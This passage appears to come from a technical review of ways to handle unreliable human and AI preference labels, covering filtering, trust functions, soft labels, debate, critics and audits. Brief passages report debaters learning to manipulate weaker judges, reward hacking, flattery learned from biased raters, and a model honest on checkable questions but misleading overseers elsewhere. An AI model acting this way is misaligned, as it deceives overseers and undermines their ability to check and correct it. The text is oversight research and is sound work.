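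Burns and colleagues got much better results when they kept every label but also rewarded the student's own confident predictions. The median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. They also tried a training objective designed to tolerate noisy labels, but it brought no improvement.

It is tempting to place human preference data on this scale, because the agreement rates in the first section, from 63% to 77%, fall in the same range. But the scale measures accuracy. Suppose two labelers agree on 73% of comparisons that each have a right answer. On the other 27%, exactly one of them is right, which contributes 13.5 points to their average accuracy. The rest depends on how many of the shared choices are right:

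$$\text{average accuracy} = 0.135 + 0.73 \times \text{share of agreed labels that are right}$$

The result can range from 13.5% to 86.5%. If the labelers err independently and are better than chance, it is about 84%, and confidence thresholding would probably waste data. If they share many mistakes, it could be 60% or lower, but then their confidence may not indicate which labels are wrong.

### Asking the same question in several ways

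A supervisor's stated confidence is only one sign of doubt. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, looked for answers that change with the wording. They put each question to the weak model several times, reordering the answer choices or having GPT-4o rephrase the question. They then computed the entropy of the answers,

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

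where $p_k$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $k$. If five attempts at a math problem give 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%, the entropy is 1.05. It would be 0 if all five answers matched and 1.61 if all five differed. Guo and Yang kept the half of the questions with the lowest entropy.

On all four datasets, the labels became less accurate as entropy rose. With equal amounts of training data, students trained on filtered labels matched or beat those trained on unfiltered labels in 15 of 16 combinations of dataset and models, but nearly all the large gains were on one dataset, which asks whether ordinary people would find someone's behavior acceptable. On that dataset, a Llama 2 supervisor was right 79% of the time, and a larger student trained on its labels was right 67% of the time without filtering and 81% with it. On the other three datasets, filtering changed student accuracy by less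 than one percentage point in eight of the twelve combinations.

Some of the improvement may come from the rewording itself. The unfiltered student saw every question once, while the filtered student saw fewer questions in several versions. Guo and Yang also tested a method that kept every question and gave more weight to answers that came up often. This also helped on the behavior questions, but less than filtering did. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, weighting beat filtering for all four pairs of models.

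Shi and colleagues later used a similar consistency filter. Neither method can catch a firm misconception, because it produces the same wrong answer every time. Guo and Yang expect this to matter less with human annotators, who are unlikely to be wrong about everything. But an overseer who is right about most things can still be consistently wrong about one kind of question.

### A filter trained on known mistakes

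A filter can catch a supervisor's consistent mistakes only if it has information from outside the supervisor's answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) get this information from a related task whose true answers are known.

1. The weak supervisor answers questions from the related task. For each answer, the researchers record the supervisor's internal activations at the last word or symbol it produced.
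2. They train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict from these activations whether the answer was right. Its output is a score between 0 and 1.
3. The supervisor labels new questions, and the trust function scores each label without access to the true answer.
4. The student trains on the labels with the highest scores.

In the first experiments, the researchers trained the trust function on MMLU and applied it to five other sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science. Every filter kept the same number of labels, so none had the advantage of more data. This number equaled the number of labels the supervisor got right, up to a maximum of 2,000. The researchers used the true labels in filtering only to set this number. The table gives each student's average accuracy on the five sets. The supervisors were the smallest models in the same families as the students, with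 1 billion parameters for OLMo2 and 0.6 billion for Qwen3.

| Selection method | OLMo2 13B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.8% | 72.0% | 77.3% | 79.4% |
| Random selection | 74.7% | 78.5% | 83.8% | 86.0% |
| Supervisor's confidence | 75.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Confidence, with five examples in the prompt | 77.9% | 79.4% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| Agreement of two supervisors | 76.7% | 77.2% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
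| Trust function | 80.9% | 80.0% | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| True labels, same amount of data | 81.2% | 80.6% | 85.2% | 87.0% |

For the three larger Qwen3 students, keeping only the labels on which two supervisors agreed was worse than picking labels at random. The shortfall was about one point on average, but it reached 2.6 to 3.4 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't explain the shortfall or report how many of the agreed labels were right. The supervisors may have made the same mistakes, or they may have agreed mainly on questions too easy to teach the students much. For the OLMo2 students, the agreement filter beat random selection.

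The trust function did best in all four columns. Its results were not significantly different from those with true labels for five of the eight students in this experiment, and were better for one. But a much simpler method, putting five worked examples in the prompt before measuring the supervisor's confidence, brought the three Qwen3 students within 0.6 points of the trust function.

For OLMo2 13B, the trust function beat random selection by 6.2 points on average, but about four fifths of that gain came from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Training on randomly selected labels lowered the student's score there from 65.4% to 54.2%, while training on trusted labels raised it to 78.8%. The trust function perfectly separated the supervisor's right answers from its wrong ones on OpenBookQA's training questions, even though the supervisor got only a third of the test questions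 right. Perfect separation would be surprising on unfamiliar questions, so the supervisor's pretraining data may have included these questions with their answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used chess to study how the filter works because they were concerned about contaminated data in the other tasks.

On competition math, about 31% of the labels that the trust function kept from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 supervisor were wrong. A 4-billion-parameter student trained on them still scored 22.0% on problems from AIME, a high-school competition, which was above the 19.6% for random selection and close to the 22.9% for true labels.

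Earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve even when the training rewards are wrong, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Llama student. In this case, filtering by confidence was worse than not filtering. The student scored 45.8% before training, 43.0% after training on random labels and 41.3% after training on the supervisor's most confident ones. With the trust function, it scored 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with true labels.

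### What the trust function keeps

The trust function favors easy questions. When the supervisor was the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the easiest band of math problems made up 12% of the pool but 57% of the selected problems. The hardest band's share fell from 32% to 3%. In chess, the selected puzzles also had lower difficulty ratings than a random sample.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew a random sample with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the trusted puzzles to find out whether easier puzzles explained the gains. They also tested replacing the supervisor's moves on the trusted puzzles with the official solutions. The supervisor was Qwen3 0.6B, and each student trained on 50,000 puzzles.

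| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, supervisor's moves | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random puzzles matched for difficulty, supervisor's moves | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Trusted puzzles, supervisor's moves | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Trusted puzzles, official moves | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Unfiltered puzzles, official moves | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

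Easier puzzles accounted for most of the smallest student's gain and about a third of the 4B student's, but made the two largest students slightly worse. This fits Selective DPO's finding that larger models need less filtering of hard examples. The larger students' gains must come from another property of the selected puzzles, most likely cleaner labels.

About 95% of the trusted moves matched the official solution. Many of the rest weren't mistakes. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, often rated the supervisor's move above the official one. Replacing these moves with the official ones changed fewer than 5% of the labels but lowered every student's score by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Counting every mismatch with the official solution as an error therefore overstates how many bad labels the filter let through. Preference data could have the same problem if the experts who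 supply the trusted labels sometimes choose the worse answer.

The table is weaker evidence for the researchers' view that most of the benefit comes from choosing the right examples. When both sets used official moves, two students did better with the trusted puzzles than with the unfiltered ones, and the other two did slightly worse. Small differences may also be noise, since in a separate test the 1.7B student did worse with 50,000 trusted puzzles (25.4%) than with 25,000 (27.4%).

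The OLMo2 results show that clean labels are not always enough. About 93% of the trusted moves from the OLMo2 supervisor were right, but the 13B student trained on them solved only 41.5% of test puzzles, compared with 54.5% after training on official moves. Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain a 13-point gap when they make up only about 7% of the data. Leaving out the puzzles that the filter removed probably hurt the student more, though Uzunoğlu and colleagues didn't test this.

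Their percentages for how much of the benefit of true labels a filter recovers also need careful interpretation for chess. None of the students could solve any puzzles before training, often because they failed to write a valid move. Learning the format therefore counts as part of the recovery, and even random labels recovered 95.5% of the benefit for Qwen3 14B.

Filtering can also improve the next round of labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a series of Qwen3 models, each on trusted labels from the previous one. The last model, a 14B, solved 48.2% of puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model and 39.1% at the end of a similar series without filtering.

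### Where a trust function breaks down

How well a trust function works depends on its training data. One measure is the chance that it scores a right label higher than a wrong one, which would be 50% for guessing. In chess, this rose from 76% with 100 labeled examples to 84% with 1,000 and 96% with 50,000. A trust function trained on MMLU averaged 92% on the five other sets of multiple-choice questions with the Qwen3 supervisor. But one trained on chess reached only 56% on multiple-choice questions, so what it had learned about errors in chess was almost no help there.

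Even within multiple choice, the results varied by subject. The trust function was nearly perfect on three of the science sets, but with the OLMo2 supervisor it reached only 69% on SocialIQA, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions. About a quarter of the labels it kept from that set were wrong. Of the five sets, SocialIQA is probably the closest to the judgments in preference data.

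A developer also has to decide how many labels to keep, and outside an experiment the number of right labels is unknown. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest checking a few thousand labels from the new task and choosing the lowest cut-off at which an upper bound on the error rate stays under a target. If a share $\hat r$ of the $n$ checked labels above the cut-off is wrong, the bound is

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

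where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true error rate is higher. In their chess example, about 470 of 3,000 checked puzzles were above the chosen cut-off. With $\delta$ at 10%, the second term is about 5 percentage points, so at most 5% of those labels could be wrong if the bound was to stay under 10%. This cut-off kept 16% of the data, and the true error rate did stay below 10%. But trying thousands of cut-offs makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. When the researchers corrected for this, none of the cut-offs met the target.

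The method is harder to apply to people's preferences. Human overseers have no activations to record, so a developer would need other signs of a mistake. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. An AI judge's activations can be recorded, but the developer still needs to know which of its past judgments were right. If the overseers who decide this are swayed by confident praise, the trust function will learn to trust labels that reward such praise.

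### A test on preference data

Burns and colleagues tried confidence thresholding on language tasks and chess, but not on preference comparisons. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, ran a similar test on Anthropic's comparisons. They trained a weak model on 30% of the human labels and had it label the remaining comparisons. They then applied a margin filter, keeping the comparisons where the weak model's scores for the two answers were furthest apart, and trained a larger model on them with DPO. The weak models matched the human choice on about 63% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the model and the part of the dataset.

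Afzali and colleagues measured success by how often one of Skywork's reward models preferred the trained student's answer to that of its starting version.

| Labels used for training | OPT 1.3B student | Qwen2.5 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model's most confident 30% | 67.7% | 71.3% |
| Weak model's most confident 50% | 67.5% | 68.4% |
| All of the weak model's labels | 65.9% | 63.2% |
| Human labels | 64.4% | 61.8% |

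On these figures, a small model's most confident labels are better than human ones. But in the paper's main comparison, the same two students score much higher with human labels on the same dataset (71.5% and 71.1%). By those scores, human labels are better than the filtered labels for the first student and equal to them for the second. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once and don't explain why the scores for human labels differ.

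The measure may be a poor test of whether labels are right. The main comparison also included an older way of training the weak model. Its labels matched the human choice only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, yet the 7B student trained on them scored 72.0%. One possible reason is that each student's starting version had been trained to imitate the answers that the labels marked as better, so bad labels can produce a worse starting version, which is easier to beat.

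The best cut-off also differed between parts of the dataset, and weighting did better than any of the cut-offs tested. Afzali and colleagues kept every comparison and multiplied its effect on training by

$$2\,\big(\sigma(g) - 0.5\big)$$

where $g$ is the gap between the weak model's two scores. A tie gets a weight of 0, and a gap of 2 gets 0.76. With these weights, the 7B student scored 75.2%, compared with 71.3% for the best filter. The comparison between weighting and filtering is more trustworthy than the one with human labels, because both methods use the same weak model's labels, but it relies on the same measure of success.

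This experiment couldn't have detected errors that the original human labelers shared, because the weak model learned from their choices and there was no answer key.

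## Ways to use contested comparisons instead of discarding them

Afzali and colleagues found that giving doubtful labels less weight worked better on Anthropic's comparisons than discarding them at any cut-off they tried. But a low weight still treats a contested comparison as a weak version of an agreed one. A model can also learn how people's preferences were split, for example that two of five preferred the other answer.

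### Learning how people split

Suppose three of five annotators prefer answer A to answer B. A majority label records only that A won, and training on it keeps pushing A's score further above B's. A soft label records the 60%, and the loss becomes

$$-0.6\log\sigma(g) - 0.4\log\sigma(-g)$$

where $g$ is A's score minus B's. This loss is smallest when $g$ is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, so training stops pushing once the model gives A a 60% chance of winning. If five overseers had judged each flawed proof and split four to one, soft labels would hold the gap in favor of flattery at 1.39, while majority labels would push it up without limit.

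Soft labels don't show why a comparison is close, though. A gap near zero can mean that everyone finds the answers equally good, or that half of the annotators strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's, which has the same effect as soft labels. The models' predictions became less confident in general, but were no better at distinguishing contested comparisons from others.

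They then built distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. One version predicts the average score people would give an answer ($\mu$) and how widely their scores would vary ($\sigma$). The difference between two answers' scores then has an average of $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and a variance of

$$\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ allows for people rating similar answers alike. A difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 or more as a strong preference. Take two comparisons that both have an average difference of zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of people will call a tie and almost nobody will feel strongly. If it is 2, only 20% will call a tie, and 45% will have a strong preference, split evenly between the answers.

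Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model separated strongly contested comparisons from agreed ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a random contested comparison as more contested than a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored 0.40 to 0.49, and the new ones scored 0.58 to 0.65. The reported gain of 0.16 therefore starts from slightly below chance, and even the best model got about a third of these rankings wrong. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer hardly changed.

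When annotators disagree over a matter of taste, the model should learn how their opinions split. But if one annotator noticed a mistake that the others missed, learning the split teaches the model that opinions differ when that annotator is correct. There is no split to learn if every annotator missed the mistake.

### Sending doubtful comparisons to a better judge

When a comparison has a right answer, someone with more time or knowledge can often find it. *Scalable oversight* methods help overseers judge work they could not judge reliably alone. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production, so the evidence about them comes from experiments.

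The main argument for having experts review contested comparisons is that their time is scarce. In the three-judge example, 23% of contested labels are wrong, compared with 9% of unanimous ones, so an hour spent reviewing contested labels corrects about two and a half times as many errors as an hour spent on unanimous ones.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested a version of this with a stronger AI model as the expert. They distinguish two reasons for doubt. A reward model may be unsure because people are split, in which case another judge may not help, or because the comparison is unlike anything in its training data, in which case a more capable judge may well know better. They measured only the second kind:

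$$u = \sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is the model's numerical summary of the comparison, $\Sigma$ is large in directions where the training data were sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the scale. Whenever $u$ exceeded a cut-off, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers, judged the comparison instead. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks. The hard part of RM-Bench tests whether a judge favors content over an attractive style.

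| Who judged | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 87.3% | 68.0% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 on a random 42–44% | 89.1% | 77.1% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 on the most uncertain 42–44% | 91.6% | 81.9% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 on everything | 92.3% | 88.1% | 78.9% |

Using the reward model's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to send to DeepSeek-R1 clearly worked better than choosing them at random. On RewardBench, it achieved 86% of the improvement possible from having DeepSeek-R1 judge every comparison, but only 60% on the hard part of RM-Bench. Many of the remaining mistakes there must be ones the reward model made with relatively low uncertainty. The benefit for trained assistants was small. When 18% of comparisons were sent to DeepSeek-R1, the assistant's win rate on one test rose from 28.1% to 29.8%.

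People can be the second judge too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a fact-checking task on which an AI rater did better than human raters. Giving people AI assistance improved their ratings, but not enough to match the AI. The best results came from using the AI's rating when the AI was confident and an assisted person's rating otherwise. The researchers didn't use separate data to choose the confidence cut-off, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. The method also depends on the AI being right more often when it is more confident.

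The main objection is that nobody reviews the errors on which the judges agree. If reviewers corrected every contested label in the three-judge example, all 542 unanimous errors would remain. The error rate would still fall from 14.4% to 5.4%, which is better than the 8.9% an agreement filter leaves, and the developer would keep all the data.

Even so, reviewing contested comparisons would correct more shared errors than the objection suggests. Some judges got the misleading comparisons right, so about half of those comparisons are contested. Correcting these would raise the share of right labels on misleading comparisons from 10% to 49%. A student trained on the corrected labels would have almost no preference between the two kinds of answer, whereas one trained on the filtered data would strongly prefer the worse kind. Review would completely miss only the errors that every judge makes,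 because those comparisons are never contested.

### Giving the judge a critic or a debate

Experts may not be good enough judges of a model that outperforms them. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The hope is that each side will expose the other's mistakes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this, with 507 participants in total, on scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

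Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. People who were unsure at the start gained more from debate, which supports using it on doubtful comparisons, but 57.6% is not far above random guessing. In a separate experiment with several judges, a confidence-weighted vote after the debate reached 65.3% accuracy, up from 45.8%.

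AI judges gained less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. When panels of similar judges discussed the question, a correct minority changed its answer more often than an incorrect minority did. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. Discussion among similar judges can therefore turn a contested comparison into a unanimous mistake, which an agreement filter would keep.

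A simpler arrangement may give most of the benefit. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. In three of five pairs of models, this score was 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when the judge heard only the first model's defense. The other two pairs didn't improve.

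The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critique to read. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test both conditions in advance on problems with known answers. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique is enough for labeling.

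When it worked, the critic mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 points. They rejected right answers about as often as before. Overseers in the flawed-proof example also accept a convincing wrong answer, and a critic who points to the bad step could presumably correct many of them at once. But the developer has to supply the critique before anyone votes. If only contested comparisons get a critique, a proof that fooled everyone won't get one, because no one will have contested it.

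A model can also learn to exploit the critic and judge. Carro and colleagues cite work in which debaters trained against a weaker judge became more accurate at mathematics but learned to manipulate the judge. They also cite *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that training with debate makes models game the reward less than standard training on AI feedback does.

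### Letting the stronger model overrule the label

A developer can also leave the overseer's labels as they are and give the student's own knowledge some say. Burns and colleagues got their large gains on language tasks this way, with a confidence loss that adds a second term to the training objective:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_{\text{weak}}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

CE stands for cross-entropy, the penalty for a prediction that differs from its target. The student's probability that an answer is right is $f$, the supervisor's is $f_{\text{weak}}$, and $\hat f$ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. This is the same as training the student on a blend of $f_{\text{weak}}$ and $\hat f$, with $\alpha$ as the weight on $\hat f$. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 1. At the start of training,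 $\alpha$ is 0, so the target is 0.3. For the largest students, Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, which makes the target $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1$, or about 0.83.

Students trained this way copied far fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases, they matched the true labels better than the labels they had trained on. The method was slightly worse than ordinary training for small students, and it sometimes had little effect or did harm when the supervisor and student were close in size.

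None of the methods that Burns and colleagues tried worked well for reward modeling. The most useful step there was to first train the student to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, good and bad, without showing it which answers people had preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20%. A developer could use the text of contested comparisons in the same way, even when their labels are unusable.

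In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) use the student's own answers only where they are probably right, whereas the confidence loss uses them on every question. They gave a strong model questions from ARC, a set of science questions with known answers, and trained a classifier to predict which ones the model would get right. A trust function makes a similar prediction about the supervisor's answers. On new questions, the student trained on its own answer if the classifier gave it more than an 80% chance of being right. Otherwise it trained on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. The table shows the PGR on three sets of questions, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student.

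| Supervisor and questions | Supervisor's labels only | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, science | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2, yes-or-no reading | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2, everyday reasoning | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen 1.8B, science | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen 1.8B, yes-or-no reading | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen 1.8B, everyday reasoning | 21% | 21% | 45% |

The −11% means that a student trained with the confidence loss did worse than its supervisor. The selective method did best in every row, but it also had the correct answers to the ARC questions. A student that trained on those answers but couldn't replace any labels beat ordinary training but not the full method, so the extra answers explain only part of the gain.

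The classifier is least reliable on the questions where a developer would need it most. After training on ARC, its AUROC was 0.89 on the science questions and 0.79 and 0.80 on the two other sets. On GSM8K's math problems it was 0.48, which is no better than guessing. Even after training on GSM8K itself, the classifier reached only 0.69 on those problems.

Another use of comparisons is to decide when the student's answer should replace a person's. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) starts from demonstrations, which are example answers that a model learns to imitate.

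1. They split a set of flawed demonstrations in half and train one model on each half.
2. Each model answers the prompts in the half it has not seen.
3. An overseer compares each new answer with the original demonstration. If the overseer prefers the new one, it replaces the original, up to 15% of the dataset in each round.
4. They train a fresh model on the revised demonstrations and repeat the process.

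With small models as unreliable overseers, retraining from scratch on better demonstrations beat DPO on mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. DPO brought little or no improvement, and Ye and colleagues give a convincing reason. When comparisons are unreliable, DPO needs a strong penalty to keep the model near its starting version, but that version learned mistakes from the original demonstrations and needs to change a lot. Retraining from scratch avoids this conflict.

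The same advantage appeared when people had one or two minutes to write a demonstration and up to a minute to make a comparison. One person, asked to explain the term "random forest", described an unmapped forest in nature, and another chose to replace this with a model's explanation of the machine-learning method.

The overseer's choices were necessary, because swapping in new answers without comparing them to the old ones made the models worse. But they have to be right more than half the time. Suppose the new answer corrects a mistake in 100 cases and introduces one in another 100. An overseer who picks the right answer 60% of the time gains 60 correct demonstrations and loses 40. One who is right only 20% of the time, as with the flawed proofs, gains 20 and loses 80.

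Training the student partly on its own predictions, as the confidence loss does, can correct even unanimous errors, provided that those predictions are more accurate than the overseers' judgments. But if the student is confident and wrong, the confidence loss strengthens its mistake. And if the student has learned to predict people's approval, its confident predictions will repeat the overseers' mistakes.

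The problem is more serious if the student's aims differ from the overseer's. A capable model's confidence is evidence about the answer to a factual question, but on a question about what the developer wants, it may only show what the model has come to favor. Training the model on its own verdicts would then entrench that preference. Testing the student on questions with known answers doesn't rule this out, because a model could answer those honestly and mislead its overseers where they can't check. Lang, Huang and Li mention such deception as a limit of their method.

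### Telling the model who is judging

A developer that knows how the overseers are biased can describe the bias to the model. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. When the model is in use, the developer describes a better evaluator than any in the training data and hopes the model will adjust its behavior accordingly.

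In one of their two small experiments, every training answer about politics had a slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and the prompt described that slant. After training, the researchers asked the model for unbiased answers, and an AI grader judged 64.8% of them even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without descriptions and 49.4% after training with randomly shuffled ones. The model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the descriptions prevented some of the damage from the biased data, but leaving the data out would have prevented more.

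In the other experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was, as described in the prompt. When the researchers then described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model agreed with wrong answers an average of 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. Results varied widely, and three of the nine training runs failed to reduce the flattery.

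Half of the evaluators in this training range rewarded correction more than agreement. The model therefore had to extend a pattern it had seen, which is easier than working out good behavior from evaluators who all reward flattery. Preference data would need similar variety. A developer could label some comparisons as judged by hurried crowd workers and others as judged by experts with search tools, then ask the model for answers that a careful expert would prefer. Comparisons where the two groups disagree, like the roughly 265 that Jha found in MultiPref, would be especially useful because they show how the groups differ. The method might then correct even an error that all the crowd workers share, but nobody has tested it on real preference data.

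### Checking a sample of the agreed comparisons

A random check of agreed comparisons can reveal shared errors, as described earlier, and its size determines how precisely a developer can estimate how common they are. Suppose experts with proper tools check 300 of the unanimous comparisons in the three-judge example, where 8.9% of the labels are wrong. They should find about 27 errors, and the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

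$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.089 \times 0.911}{300}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 percentage points either way. The developer would conclude that between about 6% and 12% of the agreed labels are wrong. At four minutes each, the check would take 20 hours. Halving the margin would take four times as many comparisons.

Checking contested comparisons cannot replace this sample, however many the experts check. Suppose every judge makes the same mistake on 500 comparisons. Because the judges agree, none of the 500 is contested, and a review of every contested comparison would miss all 500 mistakes. To estimate the error rate on agreed comparisons from the contested ones, a developer would have to assume something about how judges err, and that assumption itself needs checking.

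The audit does take time away from correcting labels. A developer with enough expert time for 1,000 checks would correct about 229 errors by using them all on contested comparisons. Using 300 of those checks for the audit would reduce the total to about 187. The developer would correct about 42 fewer errors but would learn the approximate error rate of the 5,800 or so agreed comparisons that nobody has checked.

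The audit can also show which kinds of comparison produce the errors. If most of the 27 errors involve fluent answers with a hidden mistake, the developer can send all such comparisons to a critic, including those everyone agreed on. But 300 comparisons are too few to find rare problems reliably. An error that affects 1% of agreed comparisons has about a 5% chance of not appearing in the sample.

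The experts will make mistakes of their own, and the developer can correct for these if it knows how often they happen. Suppose the experts catch 70% of wrong labels and reject 5% of right ones. They would then fault about 10.8% of the sample, and the true error rate is

$$\frac{0.108 - 0.05}{0.70 - 0.05} \approx 0.089$$

The developer has to estimate the two rates from comparisons whose right answers it already knows, including some with the kinds of mistakes the original judges missed. Otherwise the corrected figure may still be too low.
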